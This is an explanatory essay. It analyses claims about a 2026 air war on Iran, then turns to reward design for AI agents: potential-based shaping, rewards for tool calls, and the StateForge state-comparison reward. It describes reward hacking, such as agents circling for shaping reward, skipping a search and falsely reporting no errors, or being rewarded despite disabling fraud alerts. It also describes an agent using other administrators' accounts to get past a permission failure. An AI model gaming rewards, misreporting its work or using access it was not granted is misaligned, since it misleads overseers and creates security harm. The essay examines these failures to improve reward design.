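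In the first days, the United States reported hitting more than 2,000 targets, while Israel reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs. These counts use different units, so they don't show that Israel was doing more than twice as much. Airwars estimated that Israel had also hit about 2,000 targets in four days, assuming it continued at the 500 a day it had announced for the first day. That estimate is rough, since *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Israel's first day at over 750.

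The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces and 10,200 air sorties over the whole 38 days. Its target categories add up to about 7,500, which leaves some 5,500 unexplained. But the Pentagon had already counted more than 11,000 combat sorties by day 29, according to Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran*. The count for 38 days can't be lower than the count for the first 29, so either the two offices used different definitions or one of them was wrong. Outsiders can look for craters in satellite photographs, but only the air forces know what they counted as a target or a sortie.

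All these numbers are measures of performance. After day 10, American forces settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this pace to aircraft maintenance, tired crews and a target list that was probably running out. None of these reasons concerns how much of Iran's arsenal was left.

### What the strikes destroyed

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave most of the damage figures at a briefing on 8 April. According to the Department of War's own account of the briefing, *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), Caine said that American forces destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defence systems and sank more than 90% of its regular fleet. They and their partners "attacked" about 90% of its weapons factories. They also struck more than 450 ballistic missile storage sites.

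The verbs matter. A factory that bombs have hit may be rubble or may need a new roof. Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* points out that Caine did not separate missile sites that were destroyed from those that were damaged or buried. Bombs that collapse the entrance to a tunnel may leave the missiles inside intact, and Iran had reportedly begun digging some of its bunkers out by the time of the ceasefire. Caine also did not give the number of missiles left. Other estimates varied widely:

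| Date of estimate | Missiles Iran still had | Launchers Iran still had |
|---|---|---|
| April | A third to over half of the pre-war stock | 20 to 50% |
| May | Up to 70% of the pre-war stock | Up to 75% of mobile launchers |
| November | 1,500 to 2,500, about half the pre-war stock | – |

The April figures come from press reports that Long War Journal collected, and the May figures come from reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports the November range and American intelligence's low confidence in it. The comparison with the pre-war stock comes from i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026). The November estimate can't show what was true in April, because Iran had fired more missiles in the meantime and may have built some.

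Ships and factories are easier to check than missiles because they are large and mostly above ground. The best outside support for the Pentagon is Lamson's (2026) *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, which counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites, almost 20 cruise missile sites and more than 20 drone sites that Israel and the United States targeted between 2024 and 2026. The two countries chose bottlenecks such as propulsion and guidance plants. Lamson thinks Iran can still assemble hundreds or even thousands of weapons from finished parts but will have to rebuild a badly damaged industry to make new parts. If so, newly assembled missiles do not prove that the industry has recovered. Western intelligence assessments described in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* are less favourable to the Pentagon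 because they conclude that key weapons factories survived.

### Fewer launches and a closed strait

The number of missiles and drones that Iran launched each day is a measure of effectiveness. By day 4 Iran had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones. Daniel Byman writes in CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* that missile attacks fell by 90% within a week. If that fall is measured from the average of the first four days, it would leave about a dozen missiles a day.

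This figure is also easier to check than the number of surviving launchers, because several governments track incoming missiles on their own radars. Four Gulf states published counts, but they didn't all count the same thing. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only interceptions, while the United Arab Emirates reported detections and interceptions until 9 March and only detections afterwards. The sum of these counts shows the trend in launches but not their total number. In the first four days, the four states' reports covered only about half of all launches.

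The cause of the fall in launches is less certain. CSIS suggests that the bombing of launchers and stocks, the deaths of commanders and an Iranian decision to save missiles may all have contributed. Analysts of the 1991 Scud hunt faced the same uncertainty. According to Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026), Iran seems to have chosen its targets more carefully as the war went on, so damage may not have fallen as fast as launches. The day after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called Iran's military "neutralized", Iranian missiles hit a base in Saudi Arabia and injured 29 American soldiers.

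The White House has a stronger case on Iran's air force. It says the air force flew 30 to 100 times a day before the war and not at all by the ceasefire. This claim compares enemy activity with a prewar baseline, and other countries can confirm it by radar.

Sinking Iran's fleet did not reopen the strait, which had been open when the war began, because Iran could still threaten shipping. Caine said that American forces had destroyed more than 95% of Iran's naval mines. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 2019 that Iran owned over 5,000, so about 250 could remain, or 150 on the White House's figure of 97%. Iran also kept half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats. Shipowners may stay away because of a few mines, or because they suspect there are some. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* argues that Iran's hold on the strait depends less on how many weapons it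 has than on keeping a credible threat to shipping.

The price of oil is a useful indicator because neither military controls it, and traders, like the clerks who kept Bernard Fall's tax rolls, have no reason to make a campaign look successful. A barrel of Brent crude cost $72 the day before the war and $118 on 31 March. The price was back at $72 on 1 July, two weeks after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, and rose to $108 by 10 September, after the memorandum had collapsed. But the September price also reflected attacks on Saudi pipelines and Red Sea shipping, so it doesn't measure conditions in the strait alone.

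### Which objectives?

On the first day of the war, President Donald Trump said the United States would destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its allied militias from destabilising the region and never let it have a nuclear weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Later lists of the war's objectives differed from this one.

| Date | Speaker | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
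| 28 February | Trump | Destroy missiles and their industry; annihilate the navy; stop the militias; no nuclear weapon |
| 4 March | Caine | Eliminate missile systems; destroy the navy; prevent rapid rebuilding |
| 30 March | Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Destroy the air force; destroy the navy; severely diminish missile launching; destroy weapons factories |
| 8 April | Caine | Destroy missile and drone capabilities; destroy the navy; destroy the defence industry |

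The statements of 4 and 30 March come from the White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026), which collects about thirty statements as evidence that the objectives never changed. Most mention missiles and the navy, but only some mention the militias and the air force, and the aim for missile launching shifts from "destroy" to "severe diminishing". Vice President JD Vance had said on 2 March that preventing a nuclear weapon was the president's "primary objective", but Caine's list of 8 April does not include it. The Associated Press, in PBS NewsHour's *Hegseth says U.S. military has done its part 'for now'* (2026), reported that the administration had shifted its objectives throughout the war while denying it.

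Trump also called for unconditional surrender on 6 March. A week later, according to Michigan Public (2026), he told NPR that it didn't matter whether Iran said it had surrendered, as long as the United States was dominant. On 23 March, with Khamenei's son in power, he said there was "automatically a regime change" because the previous leaders were dead. Both aims could be met under these new definitions without any further change in Iran.

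Whether the war met its objectives depends largely on which list is used. At the ceasefire, a fair judge could have counted three or perhaps four of the objectives on Rubio's list as met, since Iran's aircraft were not flying, most of its fleet had sunk, launches were far down and most weapons factories had been hit. On Trump's list of 28 February, the same judge could have counted the naval objective and little else, because Iran still had missiles and its stock of highly enriched uranium, and its militias were still fighting. Nobody could have confirmed in April that Iran would "never" have a nuclear bomb, although a single Iranian bomb would show that this aim had failed.

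### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

The officials' case is strongest when limited to what commanders were told to do. Politicians gave the armed forces military tasks, and in under six weeks they wrecked most of Iran's navy, much of its arms industry and its air defences, with 13 American deaths. Byman, who is critical of the war, agrees that Iran is far weaker, that rebuilding will take time and money, and that Israel can bomb it again because it lacks viable air defences. Vance had called the regime's fate "incidental" on the third day of the war, so on this view it is unfair to blame pilots because the government didn't fall.

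Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that wars should be judged by their political objectives, regardless of how many targets were destroyed. By July the Islamic Republic was still in power and still insisted on enriching uranium, and it had added control of the Strait of Hormuz to its demands. Keeping the strait open was part of the purpose of striking Iran's navy, a task that the Pentagon marked as complete. Caine said on 10 March that one reason for those strikes was to "sustain movement through the Straits of Hormuz", although supporters of the war can object that reopening the strait was not on the original list of objectives.

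Some of this disagreement is about facts. Inspectors could find out how many missiles survived, which factories can still work and where the uranium is if Iran let them in. Renewed fighting showed that Iran could still project power outside its borders. In July it hit countries across the region and killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and in September it fired missiles at an American aircraft carrier. The claim that it could no longer project such power was therefore false, even on Caine's short list, though the claim that the strikes greatly reduced that power remains sound.

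People who think the war was about missiles and people who think it was about Iran's behaviour can agree on every number in this section and still disagree about who won. Better intelligence would not settle that disagreement, because it is about which aim mattered and what it was worth. American military operations had cost about $38 billion by 1 August, and the strikes had killed some 1,700 Iranian civilians by the April ceasefire. None of the lists of objectives included spending or civilian deaths.

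### December 2026

The war has not ended. By August the administration was focused on weakening Iran's economy and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon, according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026). Its main tool is now a naval blockade, which Trump called "the best Blockade in Naval history" on 3 December, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

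In the new campaign, the American command says it has turned back or redirected 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* of 4 December. This is again a measure of performance. The command also says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, which is closer to an effect but needs comparing with normal traffic over the same period. Iran claims that ships are striking mines every day, which independent monitors have struggled to verify, and the United States says the strait is clear of mines. Tankers are still coming under attack. Iran's top security official says the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait are not negotiable, so the blockade has not yet produced the change in behaviour it is meant to force.

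### Rewarding an agent when the goal moves

The campaign against Iran could succeed at any one level and still fail at the next. Bombs hit storage sites but didn't destroy all the missiles, and launches fell by 90% but the Gulf was still unsafe for shipping. The percentages were misleading because the danger depended on what was left. Suppose the support agent from the earlier example has to restore an office network after 20 switches fail, and a single faulty switch is enough to keep the network down. An agent rewarded for each switch it replaces earns 95% of the possible reward after replacing 19, even though everybody is still offline. The designer should reward a working network, and can use the count of replaced switches to find out why the network is still down.

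Changing the goal during the work causes a different error. Suppose the company has five aims for the agent, each with an independent 1 in 2 chance of success. If the company names three of them in advance, the chance that the agent meets all three is 1 in 8. If it waits for the results and then names three that succeeded, the chance of announcing complete success rises to 1 in 2 for the same work, because the agent can meet any three of the five.

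Sometimes the goal should change. Once Iran had closed the strait, it would have been foolish to ignore the closure because nobody had listed the strait among the objectives in February. A designer who finds that an agent is neglecting something important should also rewrite the reward, but should score the finished work against the old goal and take a new baseline for the new one. Scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. If the designer has kept records of the earlier episodes, scoring them with the new reward shows whether the agent has improved or has only been given an easier test.

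## Paying an agent for steps: from a simulated bicycle to tool calls

If a company with 20 faulty switches rewards an agent only for a working network, replacing 19 switches earns the agent no more than replacing none. This reward matches the company's goal, but agents learn slowly from it, so designers have long added rewards for steps along the way. In a well-known 1998 experiment, an agent given such a reward learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. A year later, three computer scientists showed how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Many designers of language-model agents now reward a different kind of step: calling a software tool in a way that matches a recorded example.

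### Learning from rare successes

Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step has two options, and only one sequence works. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Every failed attempt gets the same reward, even one that went wrong only at the last step. If the designer confirms each correct step as it happens, the agent can learn the ten choices separately.

Language models have the same difficulty under a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one task, and training makes attempts that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and those that earn less than it less likely. As Zhong, Zhai and colleagues explain in *RC-GRPO* (2026), the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns 0 or every attempt earns 1. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, about 77%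 of groups of five, the size they used, contain only failures (0.95⁵). Rewards for steps can show which of those failures came closest to success.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, and a rider that keeps falling over will hardly ever reach a distant goal by luck. They used "shaping", which means adding small rewards for partial progress. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, a result quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

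For example, suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer. A straight ride earns 1,000 points and then ends. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the nearest point to the goal is 40 metres closer than the farthest point, so each lap earns 40 points on the way in and loses none on the way out. After 25 laps the agent has matched the straight ride, and it can keep circling for as long as the episode lasts. A bonus of 10,000 points for arriving only raises the break-even point to 275 laps.

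Discounting later rewards makes the total finite but does not reliably solve the problem. Klassen uses a short track with four positions and a goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth about 51 points, and going straight to the goal is worth about 103. With a factor of 0.999, repeating it is worth about 501 and going straight to the goal about 106, so an agent maximizing its reward would never reach the goal.

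### Charging for lost progress

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher in states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns points for progress and loses them when it gives that progress up.

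Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T, the discounted extra payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state along the way. The sum collapses, or telescopes, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount. The policies' ranking and the gaps between their totals therefore stay the same.

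For the bicycle, the potential can be the negative of the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the rider now earns 40 points on the part of a lap that approaches the goal and loses 40 on the part that moves away. Every route to the goal earns exactly 1,000 points of extra reward, however much the rider wanders. On Klassen's track, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. (Subtracting 9 from all of them, so that the goal has zero, doesn't change any of the rewards.) A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

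Without the discount factor in the formula, an agent can gain reward by looping between states. Take two states with potentials of 0 and 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the designer rewards the plain difference in potential, the agent gains 3 points on the way up and loses 3 on the way back, but the later loss is discounted to 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3 from the loop. Under the correct formula, the agent gains only 2.7 points on the way up and still loses 3 on the way back, so the discounted loss exactly cancels the gain.

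### Limits of the guarantee

The proof assumes that the potential depends only on the state. Without discounting, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state. Designers often end training episodes after a fixed time, in which case the last term of the sum may not be zero. Suppose the potential is the number of switches the agent has replaced, and time runs out after it has replaced 19. If the agent keeps those 19 points, the designer has brought back the reward for partial work that the network was supposed to do without. Setting the final potential to zero removes those points.

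So the extra rewards add only a constant to the total for a whole attempt. They help only if the training method uses the reward at each step to judge that step. A version of GRPO that gives each attempt one overall score would not benefit, because every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so the constant is the same for all of them and disappears when training subtracts the group's average.

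The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is the reward the best policy would go on to earn from it. A designer who knew that reward would have little need to train an agent, but rough estimates can still speed up learning. Ng and his co-authors tested agents that had to cross a square grid, where each attempted move succeeded with a probability of 80% and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. Agents learned faster with either this potential or half of it.

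Shaping that satisfies the theorem preserves the designer's original goal, even if that goal is flawed. If the support agent earns a point per closed ticket, a good potential only helps it learn to rely on quick fixes sooner.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward of a different form changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about how an environment works has no other safe choice. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that this converse depends on a technical assumption about the possible transitions, and that Porteus had published the main result in 1975. Other forms of shaping can still work in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes in robotics used simpler rewards without the guarantee. Better algorithms can also remove the need for shaping. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024)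 describes later work in which a single agent learned to steer the simulated bicycle to its target without shaping.

### Matching a recorded list of tool calls

A language-model agent acts on other software through tool calls. Each call names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as which server to restart and when. Designers seldom have an obvious potential, because it is hard to tell how far a half-finished conversation is from its goal. Instead they often record a successful attempt, called the reference, and reward the agent for making the same calls.

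Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, argue that checking only the final answer gives too little feedback for this kind of learning. Their reward, as detailed in *ToolSample* (2025), gives the agent separate points for using the right format, choosing the right tools, naming the right arguments and giving the right values. Suppose the reference call restarts print server 2 immediately, and the agent's call restarts print server 3 immediately. The agent has restarted the wrong machine but, leaving format aside, still earns three points out of four: one for the tool, one for the argument names and one for the timing.

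Other designers give no partial credit. *MATCH* (2026) lists the Tool-N1 system as an example. *SpaceTools* (2025), which used the same rule for a comparison model, split each recorded attempt into single turns and gave the model 1 point for a call only if its format, tool and arguments all matched the record. Training this way saves time because the tools never run, but the model never sees what its own mistakes lead to, so it gets no practice in recovering from them.

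Both kinds of reward are measures of performance, and both reject procedures that would have worked. An agent asked to move a file into an archive folder could copy it there and delete the original. This would leave the files in the same places as a move, but the agent would miss the reference call because it never called the "move" tool.

Zhong and colleagues loosened the matching and combined it with a check of the result. Their reward is a product,

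R = R_state × R_action,

in which both factors are 0 or 1. The state factor is 1 if the files or databases end up exactly as they would after the reference calls. The action factor is 1 if every essential reference call appears somewhere in the attempt with the right arguments. In their example, the agent has to move a report and delete a temporary file. It earns 1 if it does these in the opposite order from the reference. If it does both and then creates the temporary file again, it has made every required call but left the wrong state, and earns 0. The agent that copies and deletes would still earn 0, because a correct state cannot make up for a missing call.

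Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, add the two parts together so that one can partly compensate for the other:

R = αR_traj + (1 − α)R_state − γP_length.

Here R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalises long sequences of calls (γ is now the weight on this penalty, not a discount factor). They note that agents can look up independent records in any order, and that an argument such as the maximum number of search results can often take several values. Their software therefore generates several solutions to each task, keeps the best one, removes redundant calls and marks the arguments whose values don't matter. An agent still loses points if it finds a good solution unlike the chosen one.

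### Steps that leave no trace

The best argument for checking calls is that many useful steps don't change any data. One task in Zhong and colleagues' data asks the agent to list the contents of a folder, move a log file to an archive and search the file for the word "Error". Only the move changes any files. If the designer compared only the files before and after, an agent could skip the search, tell the user that the log contained no errors and earn the full reward. Similarly, a support agent should look up an employee's permissions before resetting a password, but if the employee is entitled to the reset, the database ends up the same whether or not the agent checked.

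Requiring the search only partly closes this gap. An agent that runs the search, finds six errors and reports none has made every required call and left the files in the right state. Neither factor in the reward covers what it tells the user. Checking the reply would catch the false report. It would also make the required search almost unnecessary for this task, since an agent can hardly report the right lines without reading the file. The password reset has no such answer to check, so the designer has to look at the steps.

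### Penalties for extra calls

Rewarding an agent for including certain calls also encourages it to make many others. Under Zhong and colleagues' formula, an agent can search every file without penalty because searches don't change the state, and one of those searches may be on the list of rewarded calls. A length penalty can discourage this, save computing time and keep agents from repeating themselves.

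The penalty has to be small, because it discourages useful checks as well as wasted calls. Suppose a test page reveals a failed repair one time in 50, and a working printer is worth 1 point. Printing the page is then worth about 0.02 points on average, ignoring the penalty for redoing the repair. The agent has a reason to print the page if the penalty is 0.01 points per call, but a reason to skip it if the penalty is 0.05.

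In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the reward by penalty factors. A successful attempt with unnecessary calls earns half the normal reward, and each step taken before the main action multiplies the reward by 0.8. An agent that asks the user for a missing order number before acting earns 0.8, while one that acts without it earns 0, so the penalty for delay does not make guessing worthwhile.

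Whether a call is necessary also depends on the model. *ToolVision* (2026) measured how often a model answered image questions correctly with and without tools. It added a reward for successful tool use only on questions where the tools helped, but penalized overuse on all questions. The attempts without tools serve as a baseline, which most rewards for tool calls lack.

### Comparing rewards for steps with final rewards

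Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one text. People had marked the relevant facts, so the researchers could reward the model for finding the right evidence, for giving the right answer, or for both.

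| Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 46.78% |
| Evidence only | 47.27% |
| Answer only | 57.73% |
| Evidence and answer | 61.40% |

Rewarding evidence alone achieved almost nothing, but adding it to the reward for answers gained 3.67 percentage points. Few tasks come with marked facts. When the researchers replaced these with automatic checks, such as whether a quoted passage appeared in the source, training with the combined reward produced a score of 60.18%. When another language model judged the steps instead, the score was 58.28%, barely higher than with the reward for answers alone. The automatic checks gave a similar gain under a different training algorithm, from 55.10% to 57.60%, so the improvement is less likely to be an accident of one algorithm.

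For tool calls, Xu, Wang and colleagues varied α in their formula and tested the results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. Equal weights scored highest, at 41.38%, and using only the calls or only the final state scored lower. The length penalty applied throughout, which may have handicapped the version that used only the final state, because a lookup brought no reward by itself but still made the sequence longer.

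Lu and colleagues compared several rewards on the same training tasks, using the model Qwen3-8B. They measured accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark's longer conversations and how often the model hallucinated a tool, for example by calling one it did not have.

| Reward during training | Accuracy | Hallucination with no tool available | Hallucination with only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
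| Each call, all or nothing | 51.9% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| Each call, partial credit as in ToolRL | 53.0% | 55.5% | 29.8% |
| Outcome of a short interaction | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |

Partial credit raised accuracy about one point over the all-or-nothing rule but led to more hallucination when the only tool was irrelevant. The outcome reward matched partial credit on accuracy and produced the most hallucination in both tests. Better training tasks mattered more than any of these choices. With the ToolRL reward, switching from its original data to tasks that sometimes required the agent to ask a question, look something up or refuse raised accuracy from 48.9% to 53.0%.

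The outcome reward in this experiment still depended on calls, because success meant using the recorded functions with the recorded arguments. It was a measure of performance, given at the end. Of these three comparisons, only the one by Xu, Wang and colleagues included a reward for what the agent had changed in its environment.

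## StateForge: rewarding the change an agent makes to its environment

An agent rewarded for matching a list of tool calls can lose reward for using a different procedure that works, and it can make every listed call and still produce the wrong result. A designer can instead ignore the calls and compare the environment before and after the agent acted. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, November 2026) bases both its training tasks and its reward on this comparison. The method accepts any route to the right result and penalises changes that nobody asked for. But the penalty does not depend on how much harm a change does, and the comparison does not show who made the change. In the 1990s, researchers proposed the difference reward as a remedy for the second problem.

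Suppose a user asks an agent to update Alice's address. If the agent updates Bob's address instead, all its tool calls may still succeed. If it updates both addresses, it will pass a checklist that mentions only Alice. Fei and colleagues use these cases to argue for comparing the whole database, which reveals the change to Bob's record in both.

### From a reference run to a task

Designers usually write a task first and then work out how to check it. StateForge reverses the order, in five steps.

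1. Software generates an environment, which is a small simulated application with its own data, rules and tools. An order system, for example, has customers, orders and stock, and a rule against cancelling an order that has shipped. Test runs confirm that tools for reading data change nothing and that tools for writing data change only what they should.
2. The software works out which tools depend on others. An agent has to look up an order's number before it can cancel the order. Following these links produces long chains of calls, and the software keeps only chains with at least one call that changes data.
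3. It fills the database with the records that a chain needs, saves this first state S₀, runs the chain and saves the last state S_g. The target is the difference between them, Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g), which lists everything the run added, deleted or modified.
4. It writes a request in ordinary language that asks for this outcome without prescribing the calls. An audit then checks that the target contains everything in the request, and that the request asks for or necessarily implies everything in the target. If cancelling an order automatically returns the goods to stock, the stock change belongs in the target.
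5. The agent receives the request, the tools and a fresh copy of S₀, but never sees the target. When it finishes, the evaluator lists what changed and compares this list with the target.

The reference run proves that the target is reachable, and S₀ is a complete baseline, which military headquarters lack. The comparison has to ignore differences that don't matter. If the reference run created an order with the automatic number 1042 and the agent's identical order received number 1043, a literal comparison would find one missing order and one unwanted order. StateForge treats the two orders as the same, and it ignores the sequence of items in a list.

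### The reward and what it leaves out

The reward for the result is

R_goal = M / (N + U),

where N is the number of changes in the target, M is the number the agent made correctly, and U is the penalty for unexpected changes. An unexpected change to one field adds 1 to U. An unwanted new record, or the deletion of a record that should have stayed, adds the number of fields in it.

Suppose the target has three changes: a new address for a customer, a cancelled order and a lower price for a product. The agent changes the address and cancels the order but forgets the price. It also creates an unwanted customer record with four fields. Its reward is 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29. Without the extra record, it would have earned 2/3.

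An agent earns the full reward only if it makes every target change and no others. Below that, the formula can rank attempts in a strange order:

| What the agent did | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes and nothing else | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| All three, and turned off the customer's fraud alerts (one field) | 3/(3 + 1) | 0.75 |
| Two of the three and nothing else | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| All three, and left a stray record of four fields | 3/(3 + 4) | 0.43 |
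| Two of the three, and left a stray record of four fields | 2/(3 + 4) | 0.29 |

Turning off the fraud alerts does the most harm, but it receives a smaller penalty than forgetting a price or leaving a record that somebody can delete in a second. This is because the penalty depends on the number of fields involved rather than the harm done.

The formula also counts a list as one field, however long it is, so emptying a list of 500 blocked bank cards lowers the reward no more than turning off the alerts. An agent that made all 20 target changes in a task and one of these mistakes would still earn 20/21, or about 0.95. A wrong value in a field the agent was supposed to change counts only as a missing change, so sending Alice's parcels to a stranger scores the same as forgetting to update her address. An agent that has made no target change correctly earns zero, so further damage can't lower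 its reward.

StateForge trains with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. If four attempts in a group earn 0.75, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, the average is about 0.60, and training would most strongly encourage the 0.75 attempt, which turned off the fraud alerts.

Giving zero reward for any unexpected change would prevent this. Fei and colleagues apply such an exact-match rule when choosing recorded attempts for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, though, an all-or-nothing rule brings back the problem of rare successes. A designer could keep partial credit and withhold the whole reward only for changes to certain protected fields, but would then have to know in advance which fields are dangerous to change. Effects outside the database would still go unpenalised.

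### Results before and after reinforcement learning

Fei and colleagues generated 544 environments, each with about 51 tools, and 1,697 tasks. The reference runs for these tasks averaged 69 tool calls. They trained two versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They first trained each version to imitate successful attempts, split into 34,782 examples. They then trained it with a reward based 90% on state changes and 10% on correctly formatted calls and a proper finish.

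StateForge tested the models on τ²-Bench's customer-service conversations, shopping tasks in which the whole cart has to be right, and the longer conversations in the Berkeley tool-use benchmark.

| Model | Customer service | Shopping | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 84.40% | 35.83% | 25.25% |
| 4B, after imitation | 85.33% | 42.50% | 27.00% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 91.17% | 43.33% | 27.25% |
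| 9B, original | 88.93% | 40.83% | 25.00% |
| 9B, after imitation | 90.57% | 45.83% | 26.63% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 91.74% | 46.67% | 26.75% |

Reinforcement learning raised all six scores, but only one rose by much. The smaller model gained almost six points on customer service, mainly in the retail conversations, where its score rose from 78.9% to 89.5%. The shopping percentages fit a test of 120 carts, in which case each model's gain would be a single cart. Both models got worse on the hardest shopping tasks.

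The smaller model outscored nine other models trained specifically as agents, and Fei and colleagues call its result the state of the art for such models. It had most of that lead before this training. The original 4B model scored 84.40% on customer service, while the best of the nine scored 74.80%.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the reward. Fei and colleagues did not train a model on the same tasks with a reward for matching tool calls, so the six-point gain could have come from further practice with any reasonable reward. They also did not train one without the penalty for unexpected changes, or report how often the finished agents made such changes. Their data gave much better results than data from two other projects, including ENVFACTORY, but that comparison covered only the imitation stage. They acknowledge that it tests the environments, tasks and recordings together.

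One StateForge result suggests that checking the final state is not enough by itself, because what the agent practises also matters. All the recordings had passed the same exact comparison with the target. In some the agent received the complete request at the start, in some it received the request in stages, and in some it had to recover from a disruption. Imitating only the recordings with complete requests lowered the 4B model's customer-service score from 84.40% to 80.20%, and adding those with staged requests raised it to 84.93%.

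### One outcome, any method, no permission

StateForge accepts only one outcome per task. If a user wants a meeting room on Thursday afternoon and the reference run booked room A, an agent that books an equally good room B gets no reward. The audit tries to reject such ambiguous requests, so the agent practises on tasks with a single right answer, unlike many real requests. Fei and colleagues list support for several acceptable outcomes as future work.

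Fei and colleagues also leave constraints on what the agent does along the way for later work. In one of their recordings, the agent had to remove Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then put it back. Just before the removal, the researchers' software demoted the administrator whose account the agent was about to use, so the removal failed. The agent tried a moderator's account, which also failed, then looked up another active administrator and used that account successfully. Fei and colleagues present this as a good recovery, and in a simulation it is one. In a real company, an agent that tries other people's accounts until it finds one with the right permissions has caused a security incident, even if the database ends up correct.

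Removing the Wi-Fi entry and then restoring it also leaves no net change, so an agent that skipped both steps would have earned the same reward, as would an agent that skipped the log file search in the earlier example. Fei and colleagues state in their ethics section that a matching state "does not establish that an action is authorized or safe".

### Checks written by hand and targets found by chance

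AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, simulates nine everyday applications, including email, shopping and payments. It also compares states, but people decided what to check. According to *ProST* (2025), a program tests the final database against several hand-written conditions, all of which must hold. Fei and colleagues say AppWorld accepts several valid solutions and detects unexpected changes. A person who writes such conditions can accept either meeting room, and can fail an agent outright for turning off the fraud alerts.

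This judgment takes time. AppWorld has 750 tasks, of which 105 are for training. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains an agent on AppWorld using only the final result, notes that with so few checkable tasks, training has to repeat them many times. StateForge's automatic targets take less work to produce but fit the user's wishes less closely.

Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go further in *STATE2STATE* by using no requests. They let a program take random actions in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (a household) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments), and save the text that the simulations print. Each saved text that they can reproduce becomes a target, such as a list of a fridge's contents or "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." The agent starts from the same initial state and receives a reward of 1 if the simulation prints exactly the target text, and 0 otherwise.

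These texts are observations, and each covers only a small part of the state. An agent could leave the fridge in the right state but the taps running. The potato text describes an action rather than a state, so rewarding it is closer to using a measure of performance.

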